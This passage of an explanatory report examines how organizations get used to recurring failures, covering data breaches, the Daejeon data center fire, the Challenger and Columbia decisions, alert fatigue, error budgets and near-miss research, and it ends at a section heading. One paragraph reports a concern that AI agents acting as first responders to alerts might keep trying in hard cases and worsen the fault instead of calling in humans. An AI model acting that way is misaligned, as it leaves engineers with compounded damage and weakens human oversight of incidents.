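# How organizations get used to recurring non-fatal failures, and what this means for AI incidents

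## Failures that recur without forcing change

A chronic non-fatal failure is one that recurs, kills no one directly, does limited damage each time, and leaves the system that produced it largely unchanged. Examples include data breaches, cloud outages and lost files. Companies and governments have had such failures for decades, and often pay for each one while keeping much the same equipment, suppliers and budgets.

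The definition requires failures to recur, which rules out freak accidents, since an organization can't claim to be surprised after several similar breaches. It also requires the damage to be limited enough that someone can pay for it and stay in business. The hardest requirement to establish is that the system stays unchanged, because some organizations fail repeatedly while steadily repairing the causes.

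After a fatal airliner crash, the international convention on civil aviation requires the country where it happened to open an investigation. The investigators are independent of the airline and the manufacturer, and they publish their findings. An aviation regulator can then legally require every operator of that aircraft type to inspect or modify it. The system sometimes fails. For example, the Boeing 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after the first of its two crashes. But a retailer that loses its customers' addresses seldom faces anything similar. It usually hires its own investigators, keeps their findings private and decides for itself what to repair.

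A breach or an outage is commonly followed by absorption, in which the costs of the failure are paid or spread in a way that puts no pressure on anyone who could fix the cause. Habituation can make this easier. People become habituated when they respond less to a signal because it has been repeated, even though the danger has not fallen.

The same pattern may now be forming around AI incidents, events in which an AI system's behavior caused or nearly caused harm. Breaches and outages have a much longer record, and several organizations have counted them for years.

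### The yearly counts

The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit that helps victims of identity crime, has tracked publicly reported data compromises since 2005. Its *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) counts a record 3,322 for 2025, 79% more than five years before. Its *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026) counts another 1,803 in the first half of 2026, which puts the year on course for about 3,600. As Infosecurity Magazine's *US Data Breaches Hit Record High but Victim Numbers Decline* explains, a "compromise" can be a breach, an accidental exposure or a leak of previously stolen data, so one theft could in principle be counted twice. The count also excludes breaches that go undetected or undisclosed.

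The center also counts the notices that organizations send to victims. It counted 1.37 billion in 2024, 279 million in 2025, and 471 million in six months of 2026. A single breach, of the teaching platform Canvas, accounts for about 275 million of the 2026 total, and those are reported victims with no confirmed US share. The notices are therefore a poor guide to the trend. The number of compromises is steadier and has been above 3,000 in every year since 2023.

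People might get used to these notices because they receive them repeatedly. When the center surveyed 1,040 consumers, 80% had received at least one in the past year and nearly 40% had received between three and five. Yet 60% reported anxiety and 59% frustration, which is some evidence that people have not simply become numb to them. A single survey cannot show whether the reaction has weakened over time.

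Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers over 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, more than 22,000 of them breaches. The report defines an incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorized party. The cases come from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers, so the total depends on who contributes and how much, and should not be read as a rate. It is the largest total in the series, but the report notes that the number of cases examined grows every year.

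Verizon's figures on repair are more useful here because they bear on whether the system changes. A US government agency keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on that list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. But the median organization also had 50% more of these flaws to fix, which implies roughly the same number of completed repairs as before. This estimate is crude because it mixes a median with an overall share. Security teams may have been working as hard as ever and fallen behind because of the extra flaws, not neglect.

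The main source on outages is the Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centers. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) grades 122 publicly reported outages for 2025 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (severe). Excluding the negligible ones, 27% were serious, with some financial loss and possibly lost customers, and 7% were severe. The list leans toward big consumer services in countries with an open press, and it leaves out most data breaches unless they stopped a service entirely. It also excludes the near misses that Uptime members report under a confidentiality agreement.

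In Uptime's survey of data center operators, the share reporting an impactful outage in the previous three years fell every year, from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. Operators are evidently learning something, which complicates the picture of failure without change. But of the 98 respondents who had suffered such an outage and answered the question, 87% said that better management, processes or configuration could have avoided it. The sample is small, and outages look more avoidable in hindsight. On this evidence, "chronic" describes data breaches better than outages.

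### The Daejeon data center fire

On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the Daejeon center of the National Information Resources Service, the agency that runs much of the South Korean government's computing. The fire knocked out 709 systems and destroyed 96 of them. Three days later, the government expected to restore those 96 within about a month, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (2025). Restoring all services took 95 days, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

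The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, an internal cloud store for officials' working documents. It held 858 terabytes, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that about 191,000 officials in 74 agencies lost the files they had saved there.

Soon after the fire, Asia Business Daily reported that G-Drive's large capacity and low performance had made external backup impossible. State auditors later found instead that the agency had chosen to exclude G-Drive from backup on the grounds that its contents were bulky and unstructured (김, 2026, *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*). For 237 of the 709 systems, the agency kept the original and the backup in the same room. Only 54 had a disaster recovery system, meaning a duplicate that can take over or restore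 the data, and only seven of those proved useful in the recovery.

The government had already had two warnings. A fire at a commercial data center in Pangyo in 2022 cut off KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, and in November 2023 an equipment fault took down 189 government systems. Staff did not learn of the equipment alert for seven hours, according to Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection Releases Findings on 2023 National Communications Network*. Kakao, the messaging company, later duplicated its data centers. But in 2024 the government barred investment in disaster recovery for its two highest grades of system until research and pilot projects had identified the best model, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Measures That Missed the Mark*.

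One lesson of Pangyo did reach Daejeon, and acting on it started the fire. The agency had recognized the danger of keeping lithium batteries in computer rooms and hired contractors to move them to the basement. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) sets out what the auditors found next: the contractors illegally passed the work down to two firms not registered for electrical construction, whose workers began dismantling the battery racks without fully cutting the power. The agency had also refused a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone. (Press accounts of the audit disagree on the date; 김 gives May 2024, The Korea Times five months before the fire.)

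This time the failure did force change, at least in the rules. The news report *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* (한, 2026) describes the position a year later. The ministry had surveyed 1,459 computing facilities and found 56 that still did not separate their lithium batteries properly. It had also regraded some 15,000 systems by their importance to the public, because systems on which lives and property depended had carried low grades before the fire. Backups, off-site copies and recovery drills became compulsory, with a target of one hour for restoring top-grade systems. But the building work had barely begun in October 2026, and whether the series of failures has ended depends on it. Thirteen key systems are due to have disaster recovery by mid-2027, other important Daejeon systems will have only live copies of their data by then, and the Daejeon center will close by 2030.

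### Who pays for a breach

The ransomware attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer in the second quarter of 2025 shows how the losses from one incident spread across several groups. According to Donnellan and colleagues, the attack halted online sales for 46 days and cost an estimated £300 million in lost sales. The loss fell first on the firm's revenue, and then on shareholders when its market value dropped sharply. A firm insured against such attacks can recover part of its loss from the insurer, which collects premiums from all its policyholders. The attack also exposed customers' data, and any resulting fraud or nuisance does not appear in the retailer's accounts.

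An attack on the carmaker Jaguar later in the year spread the cost further. It stopped factories and dealership systems for five weeks and caused an estimated £1.9 billion in losses. The disruption also affected suppliers that had no say in Jaguar's security, and the UK government provided financial support, so taxpayers took on part of the risk.

Customers can also bear the cost of a breach through higher prices. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, 38.3% of the small-business leaders surveyed said they had raised prices in 2025 to cover the financial impact of an incident. Some individuals lose far more. In the center's *ITRC 2025 Annual Report Highlights Organization's Commitment to a World*, 35% of victims reported losses above $10,000. That figure covers identity crime in general, and few of the victims could say which breach supplied the criminals with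 their data. Even victims who know the source may not learn how the attackers got in. In 2020 nearly every breached organization explained how its breach had happened, but in the first half of 2026 only 24% of breach notices did. Without that detail, victims have difficulty arguing that the firm was careless and should therefore cover their losses.

A fairly small group of people could prevent the next breach: the engineers who apply the fixes, the managers who set their budgets and, increasingly, somebody at a supplier. Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of breaches. The Identity Theft Resource Center traced 280.6 million victim notices in the first half of 2026 to 38 initial supply-chain breaches. Neither organization measures how much of the loss reaches the people who could have acted, but any that does arrives indirectly, through somebody else's contract, budget or bonus.

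The Daejeon audit offers a rare estimate of the gap between an operator's own figure and the wider loss. The agency put the damage at 59.7 billion won (about $44 million), counting the building, the equipment and debris removal. An analysis commissioned by the auditors put it at 351.1 billion won. Of that, 249.4 billion, or 71%, was indirect or intangible: lost working files, officials' lost productivity and the value of citizens' time. Such estimates are uncertain, and a different method could change them considerably. Even so, the agency's figure covered only about a sixth of the estimated total. The auditors also demanded the suspension of a team leader and discipline for those who had refused the inspection. The penalties that 김 describes concern site safety and that refusal, not the 2024 ban on recovery spending.

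### Three explanations for repetition

The first possible explanation is that organizations drift into taking more risk without anyone noticing or choosing it. People breach their own organization's standard, nothing terrible happens, and the breach becomes ordinary practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance.

Letting a failure recur may also be reasonable. Deliberate tolerance means deciding in advance to accept a stated amount of failure, and keeping that decision open to review. For example, a card issuer may budget for a certain level of fraud because preventing it would cost more than the fraud itself. The issuer does not need to redesign its system when that fraud occurs.

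An organization may instead see the danger clearly but have little reason to act, because other people bear the losses from a failure it could have prevented. This is called cost shifting, and it can produce the same breach year after year even when nobody is confused or careless.

All three can leave the same public trace, a run of similar failures. They differ in what an investigator should find underneath.

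| Explanation | Records from before the failure | Who bears the loss | What should end the repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed drift | A written standard, growing departures from it, no decision to depart | Often the organization itself | An outsider comparing practice with the standard |
| Deliberate tolerance | A dated decision with a stated limit and a date for review | Mainly the party that decided | Losses above the limit |
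| Cost shifting | Knowledge of the danger and little spending on it | Mostly outsiders | Making the party in control pay |

A budget paper from the year before a breach is better evidence that a company had accepted the risk than an explanation it gives afterwards, which may be only an excuse.

The Daejeon case is hard to classify. Leaving G-Drive out of the backups and banning recovery spending were both choices, but on the published findings neither meets the definition of deliberate tolerance, because nobody appears to have stated how much loss was acceptable. The agency's 2025 manual did not set target times for recovery. There are also hints of drift. One contractor's staff missed all ten progress meetings and nobody followed up, and when the fire broke out the center's staff skipped steps in their own manual. But drift happens over years, and lapses in a single summer cannot establish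 it.

Most of the estimated loss falls outside the agency's own accounting, which supports the cost-shifting explanation. But the audit cannot show that the agency would have acted differently if it had borne the full cost. Kakao's quick duplication of its data centers after 2022 suggests that the agency might have, since a messaging company, unlike a ministry, can lose its users. But the two organizations also differ in budget rules, size and much else. A better test would follow similar organizations through a change in who pays, such as a new liability rule that covers only some of them, and check whether those now facing the cost start to spend more on prevention.

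## How organizations come to accept recurring failures

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and published it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. For more than four years before the accident, seals in shuttle boosters had failed in small, non-fatal ways, and the paperwork shows what NASA decided each time.

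### The O-rings

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel cases. At each joint, two rubber O-rings behind a layer of putty kept hot gas from escaping, with the secondary ring as a backup for the primary. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. Any burn on the rings was therefore a departure from the design.

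In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had predicted it would close. This raised doubt about whether the secondary ring would seal. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable", and a later Marshall memo warned of "catastrophic failure". Thiokol kept the design. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody entered the damage in Marshall's problem-tracking system or raised it at the top-level review before the next flight.

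By December 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the secondary ring might not seal, and they reclassified the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and could destroy the vehicle if it failed. NASA's rules required a backup, but in March 1983, less than a week before a launch, a headquarters official waived the rule for this joint. Several managers later testified that they still expected the secondary ring to work in all but the worst cases.

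After a flight in February 1984, inspectors found erosion in two joints, and this time the staff handled it as a formal problem. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and its laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inches still held pressure. Headquarters approved the next launch based on that 0.005-inch margin, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". Originally, no erosion had been acceptable. After this approval, engineers compared each new burn with earlier burns and with the calculated maximum.

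Vaughan's theory centers on a cycle in which an anomaly appears, engineers assess it, managers accept it as a known risk, and the accepted damage becomes the baseline for the next flight. People can do careful work at every step. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that after each flight the engineers would work out what had gone wrong "and fix it so it didn't happen again."

Some of the fixes made the problem worse. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks. A higher pressure gave a more reliable check, but it also blew holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. As the pressure used on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA told the Presidential Commission that they had known about the connection.

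Two discoveries in 1985 went beyond the accepted baseline. In January a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch so far, and gas got past the primary rings and heated a secondary one. Thiokol concluded that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable." But in its bench tests that year, a ring kept contact with the metal as the gap widened at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had still not recovered after ten minutes at 50°F. In June, inspectors took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the secondary ring had begun to erode.

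Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until somebody resolved the problem or showed it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's. He did so because he believed a low-pressure leak check had missed a badly seated ring, and the nozzle joints on later flights got the high-pressure check. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out to him that if the calculated maximum was wrong for the nozzle joint, the similar calculation for the joints between the cases was suspect too. One of those joints failed on Challenger, at 31°F.

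### The foam

Seventeen years later, NASA lost Columbia and another crew of seven after a very similar series of decisions. The shuttle's external fuel tank was coated in insulating foam, and the original specification allowed no debris from the critical part of the tank. The orbiter's heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark some of them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records that Columbia needed more than 300 new tiles after its first flight, in 1981. Images showed foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions for which they were available.

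Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a block shaped by hand where the tank joined the orbiter. When a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches came off in 1983, NASA logged an "In-Flight Anomaly", which required a particular office to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Staff repaired the tiles and closed the anomaly, but the closing documents did not address why the foam had come off. After a larger loss in 1992, one office closed its file by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that there was no safety issue.

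In October 2002 a piece of the ramp hit a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging another In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had for every earlier ramp loss it knew about. Managers instead assigned a less urgent "action" and asked for a report on the cause by December 5. They later postponed the deadline until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's. Foam hit Columbia's wing 81.9 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003, and the orbiter broke up during reentry.

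Booster engineers wrote increasingly alarmed memos about the O-rings before the Challenger accident, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no such memos about foam. The foam case is therefore the clearer example of unnoticed drift. The O-ring file contains signed waivers, dated reviews and a numerical maximum, so in places it looks more like a record of deliberate tolerance. However, it contains no limit that managers kept to once the damage had exceeded it.

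### Four mechanisms

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies four mechanisms from research on disasters to AI companies: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

Production pressure makes safety work look like delay. Before Columbia's last flight, managers were trying to launch a space station module by February 2004, and repairs to other parts had used up the slack in the schedule. The pressure also reversed the burden of proof. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting because of the cold, but they had to show that flying was unsafe. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had no data to quantify his concern. During Columbia's flight, engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory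 need", which they could have done only with the photographs.

Organizations gain false assurance when they treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. If each flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96 to the power of 24), so a clean record of that length is compatible with a very dangerous vehicle. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains that engineers were also misled by mixed signals. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which persuaded them that they had fixed the fault. The worst damage seemed to come from freak conditions such as record cold. As minor damage became common, engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

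Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to describe how the way an organization divides up its work can hide the seriousness of a problem, even if nobody conceals anything. NASA had four levels of review before each launch, but the upper levels relied on analysis from the project teams below. Thiokol gave Marshall a detailed account of the damage from the cold flight in 1985, including the temperature. Two weeks later, the headquarters review received a single reference to the damage, which didn't mention the cold. That reference called the damage acceptable partly because of "redundancy", which NASA had officially stopped relying on in 1982.

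Vaughan's claim that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings and their history seems too strong. NASA's chief engineer told the Presidential Commission that he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known, and the head of the astronaut office referred to "the secret seal". The commission blamed managers for failing to communicate, whereas Vaughan blames the structure that left reviewers dependent on those managers. After Challenger, the managers involved moved to other jobs or retired early, but NASA still made the foam decisions. This favors Vaughan's explanation, although it isn't a clean test because NASA also changed many of its procedures.

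NASA's safety staff, who were meant to provide an independent check, had lost much of their power. NASA cut their numbers while it was flying more often. No witness mentioned them in many hours of testimony to the Presidential Commission, and nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the Challenger launch. The commission told NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set up the office, but the safety staff at each center still reported to that center's director and were funded by the activities they were supposed to oversee. By the time of the Columbia investigation, one person held three safety positions at once.

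### Turner, Rasmussen and Dekker

Theories of accidents help explain why standards tend to slip in one direction. The sociologist Barry Turner argued that warning signs nearly always precede a disaster, often for a long time, and that people overlook them because of what they already believe about the hazard. This view is fairly hopeful, since it means somebody has time to act. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, thought some accidents were unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways.

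Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued that ordinary practice migrates toward the edge of what is safe. Workers and managers constantly adjust how they work to save effort and money. They see the savings at once but seldom see the safety margin they have used up. Rasmussen also warned against mistaking reliability for safety, since something that has worked every time so far may still be dangerous. Sidney Dekker, who studies how organizations drift into failure, added that each small adaptation makes the next one easier to justify. On this view, an organization can drift toward failure through small, defensible steps without anyone making a reckless decision, and cost shifting would speed up the drift.

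There is also evidence from outside NASA. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covered 33 papers on healthcare, oil and gas, rail, aviation and other dangerous industries. Common themes included production pressure, culture, a lack of bad consequences and the gradual acceptance of risk. Eleven of the 14 healthcare papers discussed production pressure, but only three discussed people getting used to risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on the energy and process industries.

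The review is less convincing than Barkett and colleagues suggest when they cite it as consistent evidence that these dynamics operate in every sector. The team found the papers by searching for "normalization of deviance" and similar phrases, so it was bound to find the idea in every industry it covered. The review is better evidence that researchers in every sector have found the concept useful. Less importantly, most of the papers offered no new data, and 21 relied on secondary data. One researcher did all the coding, and the team did not grade the papers for quality.

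### Alerts, backups and exceptions

In computing, the process usually involves routine problems. Monitoring software alerts an engineer when a disk is nearly full or a service slows down. If most alerts need no action, engineers begin to ignore them, a form of habituation known as alert fatigue. They may also raise the threshold to stop the alerts, which is often right because the original threshold was badly chosen. But a team that keeps raising a threshold because nothing has broken yet is doing what NASA did with the erosion of its rocket seals.

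Some of the evidence for alert fatigue comes from railways. Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Naweed, Rainbird and Dance watched train drivers at work, interviewed them and ran a simulation exercise, with 28 participants. On some journeys, drivers routinely traveled under caution signals the whole way. Drivers had also come to interpret the signals in ways that let trains move faster, which made them more likely to pass a stop signal. A study of this kind can show that the habit exists, but it can't measure how many warnings people miss because of it.

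In a 2013 paper that the same review describes, Dillon, Rogers, Madsen and Tinsley plotted the anomalies NASA reported on shuttle missions and found that reports became much less frequent as missions accumulated before each disaster. They thought it likely that staff had stopped treating some faults as anomalies. Reports could also have fallen because engineers fixed faults, so the decline alone doesn't prove this, but the O-ring and foam problems were not fixed.

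Companies may soon hand many of their alerts to AI agents. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), the software reliability writer Lorin Hochstein discusses a proposal to make agents the first responders, who would call in a human only when they get stuck. That would spare engineers many pointless alerts. But Hochstein worries that in a hard case the agents would keep trying, make the problem worse, and leave people to sort out both the original fault and the attempted repairs.

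Backups are easy to neglect because a backup that doesn't work looks like one that does until somebody tries to restore from it. The copying program can run without an error every night for years and still produce files that nobody can restore. A trial restore would reveal this, but it takes time and may disrupt a working system, so busy teams put it off, and each month without a failure makes the delay seem more reasonable. At Daejeon, most of the disaster recovery systems were no help after the fire.

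Security exceptions become routine in much the same way as Mulloy's waivers. Suppose a company requires its teams to replace outdated software, and one team gets a 90-day exception because the replacement isn't ready. After 90 days there has been no attack, and the team asks for another 90. By the fifth renewal, running the outdated software has become normal. The manager who signs the renewal is probably asking whether anything has gone wrong since the last one, but should ask whether the original reason for the rule still applies.

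### A limit that holds

Some software teams accept failure openly by using an error budget, a written allowance for downtime that Google's engineers popularized. A service with a target of 99.9% availability may be down 0.1% of the time, which is 43.2 minutes in 30 days. A 20-minute outage would leave 23.2 minutes. While some of the budget remains, the team can take risks with new releases. Once it has used up the budget, it stops making risky changes and works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

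This tolerance is fully deliberate because the team also decides beforehand what will happen when the allowance runs out. It can still go wrong if, after an hour-long outage, a manager who wants to ship a new feature lowers the target to 99.5%, which would allow 216 minutes of downtime and put the team well within budget again.

An organization that changes its behavior after a failure exceeds the limit is probably tolerating failure deliberately, while one that changes the limit instead is probably drifting. There can be good reasons to move a limit, for example if a survey shows that users don't mind longer outages, so the evidence for the change also matters. It should show how much harm the failure does, not just that nothing terrible has happened yet.

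NASA does badly on this test. Thiokol's 1984 laboratory work was at least evidence about what a damaged ring could withstand. When the 1985 nozzle ring then exceeded the maximum, NASA changed the leak check for that type of joint but kept flying with the other joints, relying on much the same analysis. The foam decision is a clearer example, because managers gave the October 2002 strike a lower classification than earlier ones even though NASA had never tested what a piece of the ramp would do to the front edge of a wing.

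Error budgets suit only small, recoverable failures. A service can make up for a bad week by running well for the rest of the month, but later good performance does not restore destroyed files. A 30-day average is the wrong kind of limit for backups, or for anything that could kill people.

### The hindsight objection

All of the famous cases of normalized deviance end in disaster, because the disasters led researchers to study them. No commission investigates an organization that bent its rules for 20 years without harm. The case studies therefore can't show how often drift ends harmlessly, and it may nearly always do so. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how the process works and not how often it ends in failure. In the review by Sedlar and colleagues, one paper on the oil and gas industry states that shortcuts rarely lead to serious safety problems and often help a company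 meet its targets.

The Challenger file also includes a recurring problem that was harmless. The shuttle's booster was based on that of the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with one O-ring in each joint. In March 1984 an engineer with Titan experience told Mulloy that in Titan test firings, too, pressure had routinely reached the rings through a single path in the putty. Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure. The engineer thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail and recommended a panel to study the putty, but it was not absurd for a manager in 1984 to take comfort from Titan's record.

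The best reply to the charge of hindsight is that investigators have evidence besides the outcome. During the same years and under the same pressures, NASA grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, because of faults such as damaged wiring and a cracked fuel duct. So it could stop for a clear danger, but it treated ambiguous, repeated problems differently. The written objections also predate the accident, and some predate the first flight, so hindsight cannot have influenced them.

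This reply defends the mechanism well but does much less to show how dangerous drift usually is. Investigators read the O-ring memos only after the O-rings had failed, and NASA's files may well contain memos expressing equal worry about parts that never gave any trouble. To measure how often relaxed standards lead to failure, researchers would have to start with a set of relaxed standards and track what happened after each one. Computing would be a good field for this, since a large company may grant hundreds of security exceptions a year and keeps records of its incidents. It could compare the number of breaches in systems whose exceptions it kept renewing with the number in similar systems whose exceptions it allowed to expire.

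## Why close calls are read as successes

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, partly by chance. Reviewers have to weigh how close the system came to failing against the fact that it held. NASA's managers were reassured when shuttles returned safely with burned seals. Researchers have since tested whether other people judge near misses the same way, and whether doing so is a mistake.

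People tend to ignore or misinterpret small failures that do no immediate harm, which are much more common in everyday business than dramatic near misses. A dramatic near miss leaves people shaken and looking for lessons. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, give the example of a firefighter who leaves a building moments before it collapses.

### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to each rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager with the near miss about the same rating as the one who had succeeded, and gave a lower rating only to the manager who had failed.

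Chance separates a near miss from a failure, so someone judging the decisions alone would have rated those two managers about equally. The participants showed outcome bias: they judged a decision by how it turned out, not by what the manager knew at the time. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, reports evidence that the same bias affects how pilots see past close calls. Outcomes deserve some weight, since a rater seldom knows everything the manager knew. But a near miss also exposes a weakness that a clean success doesn't, so it should have lowered the manager's rating by at least a few points. An organization that rates its staff this way will promote some people for being lucky.

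Dillon and Tinsley then studied how people act after hearing of a near miss. Participants managed the daily operation of a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged, and students had payoffs attached to the task. According to their supplement, everyone in one of these experiments saw the same data on failures, but one group also saw a paragraph about near misses at the end of the screen. That group was more inclined to choose the riskier option.

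Dillon and Tinsley think this happened because of a fall in felt risk, which is how dangerous a situation seems, rather than in calculated risk, which is the probability of failure a person would work out from the data. After a near miss, felt risk fell, but people did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability, which would have been a kind of learning whether or not the new estimate was right. They speculate that the feeling comes from association and the probability from applying rules. If they are right, a company's risk register could show the same figure year after year while its staff took more and more chances, and an auditor who checked only the register would find nothing wrong.

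A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions about evacuating a household before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants ranged from novices to people with expertise in the hazard. Those who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions.

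People can often read the same close call as a success or as a near-disaster. On PreventionWeb, a United Nations site about disaster risk, Dillon gives the example of a mudslide that spares a house because of where the trees happened to grow. The owner could decide that the house is in a safe place, or that only the trees saved it. The wording of an incident report can also influence which reading people choose. Someone might write "the backup power worked as designed" or "we were one flat battery away from losing the building" about the same night.

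The benefit of the alarming version is less clear. In another hurricane experiment, Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told some participants about a harmless near miss, others about a near miss with obvious bad consequences, and others nothing. Those who heard about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than the other two groups. They had also become more optimistic in general, which helped explain their choices, but their appetite for risk had not changed. The alarming details at least avoided creating false comfort, but this comparison doesn't establish that they made people more careful than hearing nothing.

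Expertise seems to offer little protection against misreading near misses. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that information about earlier near misses can lower people's sense of risk when it shouldn't. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that their studies found less protective behavior among professional risk experts as well as the general public.

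One small group of researchers ran most of these experiments, so results from outside the group are valuable. Kirshner (2021) reports four studies in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* and attributes the risky decisions to base-rate neglect, which means paying too much attention to the details of the case at hand and too little to how often such cases go wrong.

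A more serious limitation is that many participants were reacting to a description of a hurricane and had no house of their own at stake. Dillon's account on PreventionWeb also mentions a field study of two real hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, which found no "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning because the last one was a false alarm. A false alarm is not quite the same as a near miss, but the study is a reason to be cautious about assuming that people facing a real storm behave like people reading about one.

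### How much comfort a close call should give

The experiments can't show whether people are wrong to feel safer after a close call. Surviving something dangerous is evidence that the system is sturdier than it might have been, and a sensible person should take that evidence into account.

Suppose a data center sometimes loses its main power and its batteries keep it running. If its safety margins are wide, 1% of power losses will end in disaster. If they are thin, 10% will. The managers don't know which is true and at first consider the two equally likely.

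The center then survives five close calls. With wide margins, the chance of surviving all five was 0.99 to the power of 5, or 95%. With thin margins, it was 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59%. Because the two possibilities started out equally likely, the probability that the margins are thin is now 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.95), or about 38%. The managers are right to be somewhat reassured, but a single survival should have reassured them very little, since it would have lowered the probability only from 50% to 48%.

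The number of close calls also matters. Suppose the center used to have one a year, had all five of these in the past year, and can expect five more in the next. The chance of at least one disaster in five close calls is 41% with thin margins and 4.9% with wide ones. Given a 0.38 probability that the margins are thin and 0.62 that they are wide, the chance of a disaster in the next year is 0.38 × 41% + 0.62 × 4.9%, or about 19%.

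| | At the start | After five survived close calls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the margins are thin | 50% | 38% |
| Chance that the next close call ends in disaster | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| Close calls expected per year | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of a disaster within a year | 5.5% | 19% |

Each close call has become a little less worrying, but the center is more than three times as likely to have a disaster in the coming year. At five close calls a year, it would need to survive 43 in a row, which would take more than eight years, before the yearly risk fell back to 5.5%. A manager who checks only whether the system held after each event would notice that close calls had become less worrying but miss the increase in yearly risk.

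This also helps explain why safety specialists and other staff can disagree about the same events. A specialist may already know from hundreds of similar sites that about one close call in 20 ends badly, so they learn almost nothing from another survival and see the rising number of close calls as a warning. Someone without that knowledge has to judge the danger from the events themselves, and is right to find each survival slightly reassuring. The specialist could probably persuade them more easily with the figures from other sites than with another account of a lucky escape.

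The example depends on two assumptions that may be wrong in practice. The first is that the safety margins are fixed. Aging batteries could make close calls more common and each one more dangerous, and past survivals would then be less reassuring. The second is that the increase in close calls is real. If staff have only become better at reporting them, the true number may not have changed, and the jump to 19% would not be real either.

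Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were making this kind of calculation, known as Bayesian updating. The participants felt less at risk without lowering their probability estimates to match, which suggests that they mostly weren't. They had also seen data on failures, so they had less to learn from a near miss than the managers in the example did. Some increase in risk-taking may still have been reasonable, and the experiments are better evidence of how people reached their decisions than of how wrong those decisions were.

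### What airlines and launch companies learned from

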